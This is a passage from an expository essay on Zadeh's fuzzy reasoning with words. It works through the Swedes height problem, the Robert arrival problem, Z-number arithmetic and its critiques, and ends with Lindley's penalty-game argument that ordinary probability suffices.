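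Interval calculation gives the same figures without the formula. The alpha-cut of "most" at level 0.5 is the range from 0.7 to 1. Putting these two ends into 15*p* − 10 gives gains from $0.50 to $5, which is the alpha-cut of the answer at level 0.5. Kreinovich and Xiang make the general point in *Towards Fast Algorithms for Processing Type-2 Fuzzy Data* that the extension principle amounts to ordinary interval calculation carried out level by level. A fuzzy answer of this kind consists of a lower and an upper bound at each level, so fuzzy sets differ less from bounds than Zadeh's arguments against interval methods might suggest.

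According to Zadeh, most engineering applications use a simpler rule. It applies when if-then rules describe the function, as in the Honda automatic transmission he showed in Warsaw. One of the transmission's six rules changes the gear setting by −3 if the speed is low and the setting is high. If the speed is low to degree 0.7 and the setting is high to degree 0.4, the rule applies to degree 0.4. The controller caps each rule's conclusion at the degree to which that rule applies, then combines the capped conclusions.

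The Swedes problem needs a stronger version of the extension principle. The premise limits the proportion of Swedes who are tall, and the question is about their average height. Neither is a function of the other. The same proportion can go with many averages, and the same average with many proportions, but both depend on the heights of individual Swedes. Zadeh's generalized extension principle covers such cases. If f(u) is the quantity that the premise limits, q(u) the quantity in question and u the complete list of underlying values, then

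μ_q(v) = sup μ_A(f(u)), subject to q(u) = v

To find out how possible an answer v is, one looks at every state of the world in which v would be correct and finds the one that best fits the premise. The possibility of v is the degree to which that state fits.

### The average height of Swedes

"Most Swedes are tall" first needs a way of counting people who are only partly tall. Zadeh used the sigma-count, which adds up the degrees. Let "tall" rise steadily from degree 0 at 170 cm to degree 1 at 190 cm. Three Swedes of 165, 180 and 195 cm are then tall to degrees 0, 0.5 and 1, which makes one and a half tall Swedes out of three, a proportion of 0.5. In the explanatory database the underlying values are the heights h₁ to h_N of all N Swedes, and the premise translates as

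(1/N) Σ μ_tall(h_i) is most

while the average height is (1/N) Σ h_i. For each possible average, the generalized principle requires the list of heights that makes the proportion of tall people fit "most" as well as possible.

Zadeh left the problem in that form. It takes only a little more work to get numbers, if "most" is defined as in the bet and everybody is between 150 and 200 cm tall. To make the average as low as possible for a given proportion *p* of tall people, put that share of the population at exactly 190 cm, the least height that counts as fully tall, and everyone else at 150 cm. (People of in-between heights do not help. Two Swedes of 180 cm count as one tall person, and so do one of 190 and one of 150, but the second pair has an average of only 170.) The lowest average is therefore

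150(1 − *p*) + 190*p* = 150 + 40*p*

This is 174 cm at *p* = 0.6 and 182 cm at *p* = 0.8. An average below 174 cm is impossible, because it would need a proportion below 0.6, which is not "most" to any degree. The degree of possibility rises steadily from 0 at 174 cm to 1 at 182 cm, passing 0.5 at 178 cm. It stays at 1 up to 200 cm, because everybody might be 200 cm tall and "most", as defined here, includes "all".

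The premise "most Swedes are tall", however, does not include the minimum height of 150 cm. If the shortest Swede may be 130 cm tall, the lowest average becomes 130 + 60*p*, and the two figures drop from 174 and 182 cm to 166 and 178 cm. If "Swedes" includes newborn babies of 50 cm, they drop to 134 and 162 cm. The general formula is L + (190 − L)*p*, where L is the lowest height allowed. Zadeh's Warsaw slides restrict heights to a range from *a* to *b* but give no values for either.

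The result also depends on the assumed distribution of heights. The lowest averages in the calculation above came from assuming that everyone is either 150 or 190 cm tall. If heights instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 cm, which is closer to the distribution among adults of one sex, an average below about 182 cm is impossible, and only averages of about 188 cm or more are fully possible. The sentence and the membership functions are the same, but the possibility of an average of 180 cm drops from 0.75 to 0. Someone who disagreed with the answer would accept the logic but ask where the other assumptions came from.

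Zadeh was aware that such reasoning draws on outside knowledge. Another problem in his slides asks for the difference in age between Vera and Pat. Vera has a son in his late twenties and a daughter in her late thirties. Pat has a daughter close to thirty and has been a practising dermatologist for close to 20 years. Zadeh added that women have children between the ages of about 16 and about 42, and that doctors start to practise between about 20 and about 40. If the vague figures are taken as 28, 38, 30 and 20 years, Vera is at least 38 + 16 = 54 because of her daughter and at most 28 + 42 = 70 because of her son. Pat is between 46 and 72 based on her daughter's age and between 40 and 60 based on her years of practice, so she is between 46 and 60. Vera could therefore be anything from 6 years younger than Pat to 24 years older.

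Zadeh called a problem "open" if the solver may add knowledge of this kind and "closed" if not. If the problem about Vera is treated as closed, it has hardly any answer. The same is largely true of the Swedes problem, but the added knowledge is harder to notice there because it enters as the limits of a range instead of a separate premise.

### Combining two statements about "most"

Zadeh also used sigma-counts to do arithmetic on "most". For example, he concluded from "most Swedes are tall" and "most Swedes are blond" that "2 most minus 1" Swedes are both.

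Suppose that Swede number i is tall to degree t_i and blond to degree b_i, and so both to degree min(t_i, b_i). For any two numbers, the smaller plus the larger equals their sum, and no degree is larger than 1. Hence

min(t_i, b_i) = t_i + b_i − max(t_i, b_i) ≥ t_i + b_i − 1

When averaged over all the Swedes, the left-hand side becomes the proportion who are both tall and blond, and the right-hand side becomes T + B − 1, where T is the proportion who are tall and B the proportion who are blond. If T and B are both "most", the right-hand side is 2 most − 1. With "most" rising from 0.6 to 0.8, "2 most − 1" rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

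The derivation gives a lower bound on the proportion who are both tall and blond. That proportion also cannot exceed either T or B, because min(t_i, b_i) is never larger than t_i or b_i. If 70 of 100 Swedes are tall and 70 are blond, at least 40 are both (when all 30 of the short ones are blond) and at most 70 are (when the tall ones and the blond ones are the same people). The premises allow any proportion from "2 most minus 1" up to "most", so the conclusion has to be "at least 2 most minus 1".

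Leaving out "at least" does no harm if the membership function of "most" stays at 1 up to a proportion of 1. The function of "2 most minus 1" then does the same, so the fuzzy set already contains all the higher proportions. Rajati (2015), in *Advances in Linguistic Data-Oriented Uncertainty Modeling, Reasoning, and Intelligent Decision Making*, a dissertation from the University of Southern California, states more generally that "at least Q" is the same as "Q" if the membership function of Q never falls. But he thought that the function of "most" should fall, since people who say that most Swedes are tall usually imply that some are not.

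Suppose "most" reaches 1 at a proportion of 0.8, stays there until 0.9 and falls to 0 at 1. Then "2 most minus 1" reaches 1 at 0.6, starts to fall at 0.8 and is only 0.5 at 0.9. But if 90 per cent of Swedes are tall and the same 90 per cent are blond, both premises hold to degree 1 and the proportion who are both is 0.9. Without "at least", the rule would treat this fully possible proportion as only half possible.

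A companion rule multiplies the quantifiers. If Q₁ A's are B's, and Q₂ of those that are both A and B are C's, then Q₁ × Q₂ A's are both B and C. Rajati gives an example with exact numbers. If 50 per cent of a department's students are graduate students and 80 per cent of those hold a certain visa, then at least 40 per cent of the students hold it, since some undergraduates may hold it too. If both quantifiers are the fuzzy "most", the result is "most squared", whose membership rises between the proportions 0.36 and 0.64 on the figures used here.

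In Warsaw, Zadeh reasoned from the premises that most people who overeat become obese and that most people who overeat and are obese have high blood pressure. He concluded that somebody who overeats and is obese has a probability of "most squared" of developing high blood pressure. This is a mistake, because the second premise directly gives a probability of "most" for such a person. "Most squared" applies to a person known only to overeat, and it is then a minimum, since people who overeat without becoming obese can also have high blood pressure.

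### What the calculation costs

The Swedes problem had a short solution because all its membership functions were made of straight lines and the worst case was easy to guess. Other problems generally have no such shortcut. Zadeh considered a box of balls of different sizes, most of them large, and asked how probable it is that a ball drawn at random is small. Finding the answer takes a nonlinear program, a search for the best value of a quantity when the relations between the variables are not all straight lines. The program has one unknown for each ball and must be solved again for each candidate answer.

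Zadeh wrote that approximate methods for exploiting the tolerance for imprecision were needed but did not exist. Without them, he conceded, finding a solution might take more computation than the imprecision of the words justified. This was an awkward admission, because under the *don't need* rationale words were supposed to reduce computation. He suggested neural networks or evolutionary methods, which improve a set of trial solutions by variation and selection. He also noted that most of the rules he had listed apply only to possibilistic limits, and that the other kinds would need their own rules.

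More than fifteen years after the 1999 article, Rajati wrote that exact formulas for problems of this kind were "presently hopeless". He described his own program as arguably the first implementation of Zadeh's solution to some of them. One of his test cases starts from "probably product X has high reliability" and asks how probable it is that the reliability is at each of eight levels, from "none to very little" to "extremely high". The unknown is the probability distribution of the time until the product fails, and infinitely many distributions are possible. Rajati restricted the search to the Weibull family, which reliability engineers often use and in which two numbers determine each distribution. He used 500 values for each number, which gave 250,000 distributions.

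For each distribution, the program computed the probability that reliability is high and looked up how well that number fits "probable". It then computed the probability of the level in question, such as "extremely high", and plotted the fit against this second probability. The upper edge of the resulting cloud of 250,000 points is the answer, because it shows the fit of the best-fitting distribution for each value of the second probability, as the generalized extension principle requires.

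This is fast enough when each curve is described by two numbers. But Rajati pointed out that the heights of men and women together need a mixture of two bell curves, which takes five numbers. Trying 500 values for each number gives about 31 trillion combinations. Someone must also choose the family of curves beforehand, and Rajati called the knowledge this requires a luxury that may not always be available. A caller who knows only that something is "probably" so is unlikely to have it.

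### Back into words

The last stage, which Zadeh called linguistic approximation, replaces the resulting fuzzy set with the phrase whose fuzzy set is most similar to it. According to *On Quantified Linguistic Approximation* (2013), most of the available methods could produce only simple statements, statements with a modifier such as "very", and combinations of these. They could not produce sentences with "most" or "likely", although Zadeh's problems contain many such sentences.

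Rajati measured likeness by dividing the area two membership functions share by the total area they cover, so identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. His vocabulary had nine phrases, from "extremely improbable" to "extremely probable", and he based their membership functions on answers from 48 people recruited online. When he asked about "high" reliability, the answer was "probable", with a score of 0.99, as it should have been because that was the premise. The other answers were less clear. For "from fair to more or less high", the best match was also "probable", but it beat "very probable" by only 0.395 to 0.378, so a slightly different group of 48 people could have changed the answer.

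For the Swedes, the same measure gives "tall" a score of 0.85 and "very tall" a score of 0.75, if "very" means squaring the degree of membership and heights run from 150 to 200 cm. The answer in words is therefore that the average height of Swedes is "tall". If the lower limit is 130 cm, "tall" still has the highest score, at 0.71, so the verbal answer doesn't show how the unstated range changed the numbers. It also loses part of the result, because an average of 182 cm was fully possible, while 182 cm is tall only to degree 0.6.

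Rajati also got "tall", by a different method. He inferred from "most Swedes are tall" that a few are not tall, and took an average of the two groups, weighted by "most" and "few". The centre of the resulting fuzzy set was about 188 cm. A richer version that allowed for people disagreeing about what the words mean gave about 186 cm. These figures are midpoints of wide spreads, so they are less definite than they look beside a range from 174 to 200 cm. They also depend on a range of heights, 139.7 to 221 cm, that he chose himself. His "tall" fades out above 193 cm, where "very tall" replaces it. As a result, "not tall" includes people of 210 cm, who raise the average of that group.

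## Perception-based probability theory

The extension principle searches over every possible list of heights in the Swedes problem, but in the Robert problem it has to search over probability distributions, because the unknown is a distribution that gives the chance of each arrival time. Zadeh therefore needed a rule for the probability, under any given distribution, of an event without a sharp boundary, such as "Robert returns at about 6". He had published one in 1968, three decades before he wrote about perceptions.

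### The probability of a fuzzy event

Zadeh defined the probability of a fuzzy event A as the expected (that is, average) degree to which the outcome belongs to A:

P(A) = Σ μ_A(x) p(x)

Here p(x) is the ordinary probability of the outcome x, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Suppose that someone draws a person at random from a group with eight different ages and wants the probability that the person is young:

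| Age | Probability | Degree of "young" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.080 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| 35 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| 45 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.335. If "young" had a sharp boundary, every degree would be 0 or 1, and the formula would add up the probabilities of the ages inside the boundary, as in ordinary probability.

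Weiss's method for Jane's early arrival gives a range of probabilities for each level of "early". From the same figures, Zadeh's formula gives the single number 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.30, which is the average over all levels of the upper ends of Weiss's ranges.

A single number is easier to use, but it combines partial membership with chance. If everyone in a group is 30, the formula gives 0.5 for "young" because each person is young to degree 0.5. It also gives 0.5 if half the group are 20 and the other half 55, even though everyone in that group is either young or not and the only uncertainty is who will be drawn.

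Several familiar laws of probability still hold. The probability of "not young" in the table is 1 − 0.335 = 0.665, and the rule for "A or B" also holds, because the larger of two degrees plus the smaller equals their sum. But the probability of being both young and not young is 0.175, whereas the probability that an ordinary event both happens and doesn't happen is 0.

### Three stages of generalization

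In his short paper of December 2002, Zadeh described perception-based probability theory as the standard theory generalized three times, and he gave each stage its own symbol.

The first stage produces PT+, in which events, probabilities and relations can be fuzzy sets. A probability can be "very high", and one quantity can be "much larger" than another. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025), a paper on the reliability of engineered systems, uses fuzzy probabilities. In its example, a system fails if component *a* and at least one of components *b* and *c* fail. If *b* fails with probability 0.1 and *c* with probability 0.4, at least one of them fails with probability 0.46. The probability that *a* fails is fuzzy, with 0.8 possible to degree 1 and 0.5 to degree 0.7. By the extension principle, the system's failure probability is 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.368 to degree 1 and 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.23 to degree 0.7.

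The second stage produces PT++, which adds functions described by fuzzy if-then rules. The hardest version of the Robert problem requires such functions because Zadeh specified the travel time only for departures at about 5:15, about 5:30 and about 5:45, which give arrivals at about 5:40, 6:00 and 6:20. If Robert leaves at 5:37, two rules apply in part, and a controller like the one in the Honda transmission would compute a travel time between 30 and 35 minutes. No rule covers a departure at 6:15.

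The third stage adds the translation of ordinary language into generalized constraints. This produces PTp, the full theory and the first version that can take a sentence such as "usually Robert returns from work at about 6 pm" as input. Zadeh also wanted to use the translation to redefine basic concepts such as independence.

Standard probability theory is the special case of PTp in which only likelihood is fuzzy. Zadeh admitted that PTp is more complex than the standard theory, both mathematically and computationally. He accepted this complexity to stay close to the real world, because he took subjective probabilities to be perceptions of likelihood and therefore imprecise. In the abstract of another paper, he called imprecise probabilities the norm in the real world.

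### "Usually" and distributions made of words

The 1968 formula gives the probability of "X is R" under a given distribution. The membership function of "usually" then maps that probability to the degree to which the distribution satisfies the usuality constraint "usually (X is R)". For example, if the membership function rises linearly from 0 at a probability of 0.6 to 1 at 0.8, a distribution that gives "X is R" a probability of 0.7 satisfies the constraint to degree 0.5.

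In a message to the mailing list where he had debated Laskey, Zadeh used a taxi ride to distinguish this kind of statement from a plainly possibilistic one. He meets a woman called Valentina and guesses that she is about 40. Her age is fixed but unknown to him. A hotel doorman tells him that the taxi to the airport usually takes about thirty minutes. The travel time varies from trip to trip, so "about thirty minutes" is a fuzzy event and "usually" is its fuzzy probability. Zadeh then asked when he would arrive if he left at about 10.

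He offered the question as a challenge and did not work it out, but a version with precise intervals shows the idea. Suppose that "about 10" means between 9:50 and 10:10, and that at least 80 per cent of trips take 25 to 35 minutes. Whatever the departure time within that window, at least 80 per cent of trips then end between 10:15 and 10:45. The vague departure time widens the range of arrival times but does not change the percentage. If the traveller only *usually* left at about 10, on 80 per cent of days, both conditions might hold on only 60 per cent of days, because the departures outside the window and the unusually short or long trips could fall on different days.

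When a sentence or a set of sentences gives fuzzy probabilities for several fuzzy classes, Zadeh called the result a bimodal distribution, because it mixes possibility with probability. In his theory this is the default form of a distribution. His example for Robert's age was

X = low|young + high|middle-aged + low|old

The plus signs join list items, and each bar attaches a probability to a class. The probability is low that Robert is young, high that he is middle-aged, and low that he is old.

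The words used for the three probabilities limit one another. If every age belongs to the three classes to degrees that add up to 1, the three probabilities must also add up to 1. Suppose that "low" holds fully up to 0.2 and falls to degree 0 at 0.4. Three "low" probabilities could then add up to 1 only if each were near a third, which is low only to degree 1/3. A speaker who called all three low would therefore nearly contradict himself.

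Zadeh noted that the expected value of a bimodal distribution is in general a fuzzy set. To see why, let Robert be 25, 50 or 75, with each age fully in one class, and let "high" rise from degree 0 at 0.6 to degree 1 at 0.8. His expected age is

25 × P(25) + 50 × P(50) + 75 × P(75) = 50 + 25 × (P(75) − P(25))

Either of the two "low" probabilities can be as large as 0.2 with all three words fitting fully, if the other is 0, so expected ages from 45 to 55 are fully possible. Those from 42.5 to 57.5 are possible to a degree of at least 0.5, and expected ages below 40 or above 60 are impossible. If the classes instead cover ranges of ages, with young meaning 20 to 40, middle-aged 40 to 60 and old 60 to 80, the fully possible expected ages run from 36 (a 20 per cent chance of being 20 and an 80 per cent chance of being 40) to 64. In this example the vagueness of the age words affects the answer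 more than the vagueness of "low" and "high".

### When Robert is home

Suppose that Robert arrives at one of four times:

| Arrival | Degree of "about 6" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5:45 | 0.5 | p₁ |
| 6:00 | 1 | p₂ |
| 6:15 | 0.5 | p₃ |
| 6:45 | 0 | p₄ |

The four probabilities are unknown, but they must add up to 1 and are constrained by the premise "usually Robert returns at about 6". By the 1968 formula, the probability of "about 6" is 0.5p₁ + p₂ + 0.5p₃, and a distribution satisfies the premise to the degree that this number counts as "usually".

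The caller wants q, the probability that Robert is home at 6:30, which is p₁ + p₂ + p₃. The generalized extension principle gives each value of q the degree of the best-fitting distribution that produces it:

Poss{q} = sup usually(0.5p₁ + p₂ + 0.5p₃), over all distributions with p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = q

The number in brackets can never exceed q. It equals q if all the early probability falls on 6:00, so that p₂ = q and p₁ = p₃ = 0. Since "usually" never falls as the probability rises, that distribution fits best, and

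Poss{q} = usually(q)

The probability that Robert is home cannot be below 0.6. A probability of 0.7 is possible to degree 0.5, and any probability from 0.8 to 1 is fully possible. A statistician who assumed a particular distribution of arrival times would get a single number instead. Someone who works with upper and lower probabilities could read the same answer as a series of lower bounds, with 0.8 at level 1, 0.7 at level 0.5, and so on.

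For the telephone call, this is just enough at prices of $5 and $4, where the break-even point is 0.8. The station-to-station call is at least as cheap for every fully possible value of q, although the person-to-person call is cheaper for some partly possible values. If the station-to-station call cost $4.50, the break-even point would be 0.9, with fully possible values on both sides of it, and the theory would give no recommendation.

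Zadeh's additional question, about the earliest time at which the probability of finding Robert at home is high, has a similar answer. The probability does not change between 6:15 and 6:30, since no arrival times fall in between. At 6:00 it is p₁ + p₂, and the best-fitting distribution puts the remaining probability at 6:15. Any value from 0.6 to 1 is then fully possible, and values down to 0.2 are possible to some degree. If "high" means at least 0.8, the probability may be high at 6:00, but 6:15 is the earliest time at which the premise fully supports a high probability.

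Under the 1968 formula, if a man came home at 5:45 every day, the probability that he comes home at "about 6" would be 0.5. Since 0.5 is not "usually" to any degree, the theory counts the premise as entirely false of him. One might have expected it to be half true, because each of his arrivals is about 6 to degree 0.5.

The intermediate version of the problem, in which Robert usually leaves the office at about 5:30 and usually takes about 30 minutes, supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose that he leaves between 5:20 and 5:40 on at least 80 per cent of days, and that he takes between 20 and 40 minutes on at least 80 per cent. He is sure to be home by 6:20 only on days when both are true, which may be as few as 60 per cent. Independence would raise this minimum to 64 per cent, but Zadeh's premises do not include it. With two "usually" premises instead of one, the guaranteed probability falls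 below the break-even point.

### The box of balls

In 2004 Zadeh sketched a solution to a simpler form of the balls problem. A box contains about twenty balls, most of them black, and there are several times as many black balls as white ones. The task is to find the probability P that a ball drawn at random is white. Zadeh translated the premises and the question into four equations, in which X is the number of black balls, Y is the number of white balls, and an asterisk means "about". The total number of balls is expressed as "(X + Y) is 20*", the premise that most balls are black as "X is most × 20*", the comparison between the colours as "X is several × Y", and the probability to be found as "P is Y / 20*".

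He left the solution to fuzzy integer programming, which searches for the whole numbers that best satisfy fuzzy conditions. With exactly twenty balls, the problem can be solved by hand. Let "most" rise from degree 0 at 0.6 to degree 1 at 0.8, as before, and let "several" rise from degree 0 at 2 to degree 1 at 3, stay at degree 1 until 5, and fall to degree 0 at 7.

| White balls | Degree of "most" | Degree of "several" | Possible to degree | P |
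|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Every other number of white balls is impossible, so the answer is "about 0.2".

The total number of balls has little effect on the probability. If there are between two and seven times as many black balls as white ones, the share of white balls lies between 1/8 and 1/3 whatever the total, so "about twenty" mainly determines which fractions in that range are possible. But the solver must use the same total in every equation. If a box of 22 balls has six white ones, P = 6/22, or about 0.27. Dividing Y = 6 by 18 instead, because 18 is also about twenty, would give 0.33, which is wrong for that box.

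The problem with large and small balls is harder. In his December 2002 version, Zadeh specified several times as many large balls as small ones, instead of "a few" small ones, and also asked for the number of small balls. If each ball is classed as large, small or neither, the same definitions and a total of twenty give four small balls to degree 1, three to degree 0.83, five to degree 0.75, and two or six to lower degrees. The chance of drawing a ball that is neither large nor small is 0 to degree 1, 0.1 to degree 0.75, 0.15 to degree 0.5, and at most 0.25. The best fit is a box with sixteen large balls, four small ones and none in between. Someone who had looked into such a box would probably not have asked about balls in between, but the equations don't include that evidence.

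### Z-numbers

A Z-number is a pair (A, B), such as "(about 45 minutes, very sure)" in Zadeh (2011), where A limits the value of an unknown quantity X and B, the reliability, limits the probability that X is A. The sentence about Robert is therefore also a Z-number, (about 6 pm, usually). The new element was Zadeh's plan to add, multiply and rank such pairs as if they were numbers.

As *A Decade of the Z-Numbers* explains, Zadeh approached the arithmetic through a companion object, the Z⁺-number, which pairs a fuzzy value with an actual probability distribution. Adding two of these is straightforward, because there are known rules for adding fuzzy values and for adding random quantities. In a Z-number the distribution is hidden. The reliability B only limits what it can be, and infinitely many distributions usually meet the limit. To add two Z-numbers, one has to do the following:

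1. Add the two fuzzy values by the extension principle.
2. Take one candidate distribution for each quantity, and find how well each one fits its own reliability. The pair of candidates fits to the smaller of the two degrees.
3. Work out the distribution of the total, usually on the assumption that the two quantities are independent.
4. Use the 1968 formula to find the probability that the total belongs to the fuzzy value from step 1.
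5. Repeat for all pairs of candidates. Each probability that comes out gets the degree of the best-fitting pair that produces it, and these degrees form the reliability of the sum.

*An Outline of New Approach to Computation with Z-Numbers* (2026) gives an example of adding two quantities. The first is "about 2", with a reliability of about 0.8. Its membership degree peaks at 2 and falls to 0 at 1 and 3. The second is "about 8", with a reliability of about 0.5, and its membership degree falls to 0 at 7 and 9. The sum of the values is "about 10", with a membership degree that falls to 0 at 8 and 12.

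The method uses only three points for each quantity and makes the hidden distributions symmetric. A reliability of 0.8 then means that the first quantity is 2 with probability 0.8, and 1 or 3 with probability 0.1 each. A reliability of 0.5 makes the other quantity 8 with probability 0.5, and 7 or 9 with probability 0.25 each. Multiplying the chances gives a total of 10 with probability 0.45, and 9 or 11 with probability 0.25 each. Since 9 and 11 are "about 10" to degree 0.5, the reliability of the sum is

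0.45 + 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.70

When two values are equally wide and have reliabilities b₁ and b₂, the three-point method gives their sum a reliability of (1 + b₁b₂)/2. This rises with both b₁ and b₂, so the lowest and highest input reliabilities give the lowest and highest reliabilities of the sum, and no search is necessary. If the input reliabilities range from 0.7 to 0.9 and from 0.4 to 0.6, the reliability of the sum ranges from 0.64 to 0.77.

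The sum is more reliable than the less reliable of the two quantities, and two completely unreliable quantities (b₁ = b₂ = 0) would have a sum with a reliability of 0.5. This happens because the hidden distributions are confined to the range of the fuzzy value, so an unreliable "about 2" can turn out to be 1 or 3, but never 40. This misrepresents the unreliability of an estimate for a taxi ride that might end in a two-hour traffic jam.

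### Hidden assumptions in the arithmetic

Zadeh wrote that problems with Z-numbers are easy to state but far from easy to solve, and he suggested shortcuts, such as assuming that the hidden distribution is a bell curve. He also required the mean of the hidden distribution to equal the centre of gravity of the fuzzy value, a condition he called compatibility. For example, if the fuzzy set for "about 45 minutes" is symmetric around 45 minutes, the average trip must take 45 minutes.

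Compatibility changes the answer to the Robert problem. The centre of "about 6" is 6:00, so Robert's average arrival would have to be 6:00. In the best-fitting distribution, each arrival at 6:45 is balanced by three at 5:45. If he arrives at 6:45 on a share p₄ of days, he therefore arrives at 5:45 on a share 3p₄, and the probability of "about 6" is 1 − 2.5p₄. This reaches 0.8 only if p₄ is 0.08 or less. The fully possible chances that he is home at 6:30 now start at 0.92 instead of 0.8, and chances below 0.84 are impossible. The caller would get a much firmer answer, but it would depend on the unstated assumption that Robert's late and early days cancel out.

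Researchers have mostly tried to reduce the computation that Z-number arithmetic requires. According to *A Decade of the Z-Numbers*, the earliest method converted the reliability to a single number and multiplied the fuzzy value by it, which is quick but loses information. Aliev, Huseynov and Zeinalova kept the hidden distributions in *The arithmetic of continuous Z-numbers* (2016). They replaced the nonlinear problems in Zadeh's formulation with linear programming problems, which are easier to solve.

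For the sum in the 2026 example, an earlier method that assumes bell curves gives a reliability peaking at 0.71 and ranging from 0.62 to 0.79, and one that assumes triangular distributions gives a peak of 0.692 and a range of 0.674 to 0.712. The three-point method took about 0.00004 seconds, against roughly 0.05 seconds for each of the others. *An Outline of New Approach to Computation with Z-Numbers* describes its result as equally accurate, but there is no correct answer to check it against. The peaks agree closely, but the widest range is more than four times the width of the narrowest for identical inputs, so the uncertainty in the result comes largely from the family of distributions that the programmer chose. The paper describes its own method as assuming no type of distribution, but restricting each quantity to three symmetric points is also an assumption.

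Other recent work does not carry out the full arithmetic. *An Efficient Computational Framework for Discrete Fuzzy Numbers Based on Total Orders* (2025) ranks the fuzzy numbers on a finite scale in a single list, so that a program can look each one up by its position, and leaves Z-numbers to future work. *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025), on combining evidence from several sources, uses "reliability" in a different sense. It scores each source by how little uncertainty its evidence contains, then divides each score by the total so that the scores add up to 1. Ten equally good sources would each have a reliability of 0.1, however good they were, so the score is a relative weight and not the probability of anything.

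Turaev, Sarmin and Fong (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Z-Grammars and Z-Automata over a Credible-Grade Semiring*, asked whether a formal grammar, a set of rules for building strings of symbols, can track reliability along with grades. In a fuzzy grammar each rule has a grade, and a string can often be built in more than one way. Suppose that one way has a grade of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.5, and another has a grade of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.9. Turaev and colleagues multiply the two numbers in each pair, which gives 0.45 and 0.54, and report the pair with the larger product, (0.6, 0.9). Choosing the best grade and the best reliability separately would give (0.9, 0.9), which describes neither way of building the string. They proved that the algebra works for pairs of plain numbers, and left open whether it extends to Zadeh's pairs of fuzzy sets.

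They also showed how to compute a reliability from data. If places of a certain kind typically have 20 reviews, one with nine reviews might score 9/(9 + 20), or 0.31, and one with 200 would score 0.91. They noted that such a score differs in kind from a reliability that a person states in words.

### An objection from Dubois and Prade

In *A Fresh Look at Z-numbers*, Dubois and Prade (2018) pointed out a flaw in the definition. A Z-number does not reduce to the original fuzzy statement when the attached probability is 1. "About 45 minutes, with certainty" ought to mean the same as "about 45 minutes". But by the 1968 formula, the average degree of membership can be 1 only if every possible outcome belongs fully to the fuzzy set. If only 45 itself is "about 45" to degree 1, then "about 45 minutes, with certainty" means exactly 45 minutes.

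The effect is strong even below certainty. Turaev and colleagues model "about 45 minutes" as a triangle from 35 to 55 with its peak at 45, and "very sure" as a fuzzy set that is fully satisfied from 0.9 upwards and not at all at 0.8. Each minute of error lowers the membership degree by 0.1, so "very sure" is fully satisfied only if the average error is at most one minute (counting errors above ten minutes as ten), and it fails completely at two. Few commuters who say they are very sure it takes about 45 minutes mean anything that exact.

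In *Z-numbers as Generalized Probability Boxes* and the 2018 article, Dubois and Prade proposed starting from sharp sets. "Between 35 and 55 minutes, with a probability of at least 0.8" corresponds to a probability box, or p-box, a pair of curves that give lower and upper bounds on the probability that the trip takes at most a given time. The probability that it takes less than 35 minutes is at most 0.2, the probability that it takes 55 minutes or less is at least 0.8, and the probability in between can be spread in any way. If the stated probability is 1, the statement reduces to "between 35 and 55 minutes", as it should. For fuzzy sets, they suggested either averaging over many sharp Z-numbers, obtained by cutting A and B at different levels, or putting upper and lower bounds on the probability of each alpha-cut of A.

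*A Decade of the Z-Numbers* also argues that a sharp event should not have a fuzzy probability. That would rule out Zadeh's answer to the Robert problem, because being home at 6:30 is a sharp event.

With sharp sets, the arithmetic becomes a calculation with random intervals. The trip time lies in its range with probability 0.8 and could otherwise be anything. If one quantity lies between 1 and 3 with probability at least 0.8, and an independent one lies between 7 and 9 with probability at least 0.5, their sum lies between 8 and 12 with probability at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The three-point method gave a reliability of 0.70 for "about 10" from the same figures because it kept both quantities within their ranges.

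## The case that ordinary probability is enough

Dubois and Prade tried to repair Zadeh's definitions, but many statisticians thought nobody needed them. In their view, a probability is a degree of belief, and a person can have degrees of belief about anything, including what a speaker meant by "tall" or "usually". They thought the ordinary rules of probability were enough to reason with those beliefs. In 2002 Zadeh recalled critics who held that probability could do anything fuzzy logic did, equally well or better.

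In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician Dennis Lindley (1987) called probability the only satisfactory description of uncertainty. He challenged supporters of the alternatives to produce anything that probability could not do better, and worked through some examples from fuzzy logic himself. Examples alone cannot prove his claim, since a later one might refute it, but Lindley also had a supporting theorem, which he had published in 1982.

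### Lindley's penalty game

The theorem grew out of a game devised by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A forecaster gives each event a number between 0 and 1. Once the outcomes are known, the forecaster receives a penalty for each number, equal to its squared distance from 1 if the event happened and from 0 if it did not. The total penalty is the sum over all the events.

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, and the penalty is the sum of the squared errors. The penalty is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 if it rains and 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 if it stays dry. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4 would have lowered it to 0.32 or 0.72. De Finetti proved that the only forecasts no alternative can beat in every case are those that obey the laws of probability.

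Under a squared-error penalty, possibility degrees can do worse than probabilities whatever happens. Suppose it is possible to degree 1 that Robert is home and to degree 0.5 that he is not. The penalty is 0.25 if he is home and 1.25 if he is out. Probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 would reduce the penalties to 0.125 and 1.125.

Lindley replaced the squared distance with almost any smooth penalty that grows as the number moves away from the right answer. Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers (1991), in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems*, restated his result in the language of game theory. Numbers that cannot be beaten need not be probabilities, but a fixed formula must turn them into probabilities. Write f(x, 1) for the penalty on announcing x when the event happens and f(x, 0) for the penalty when it doesn't. The formula is

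P(x) = f′(x, 0) / (f′(x, 0) − f′(x, 1))

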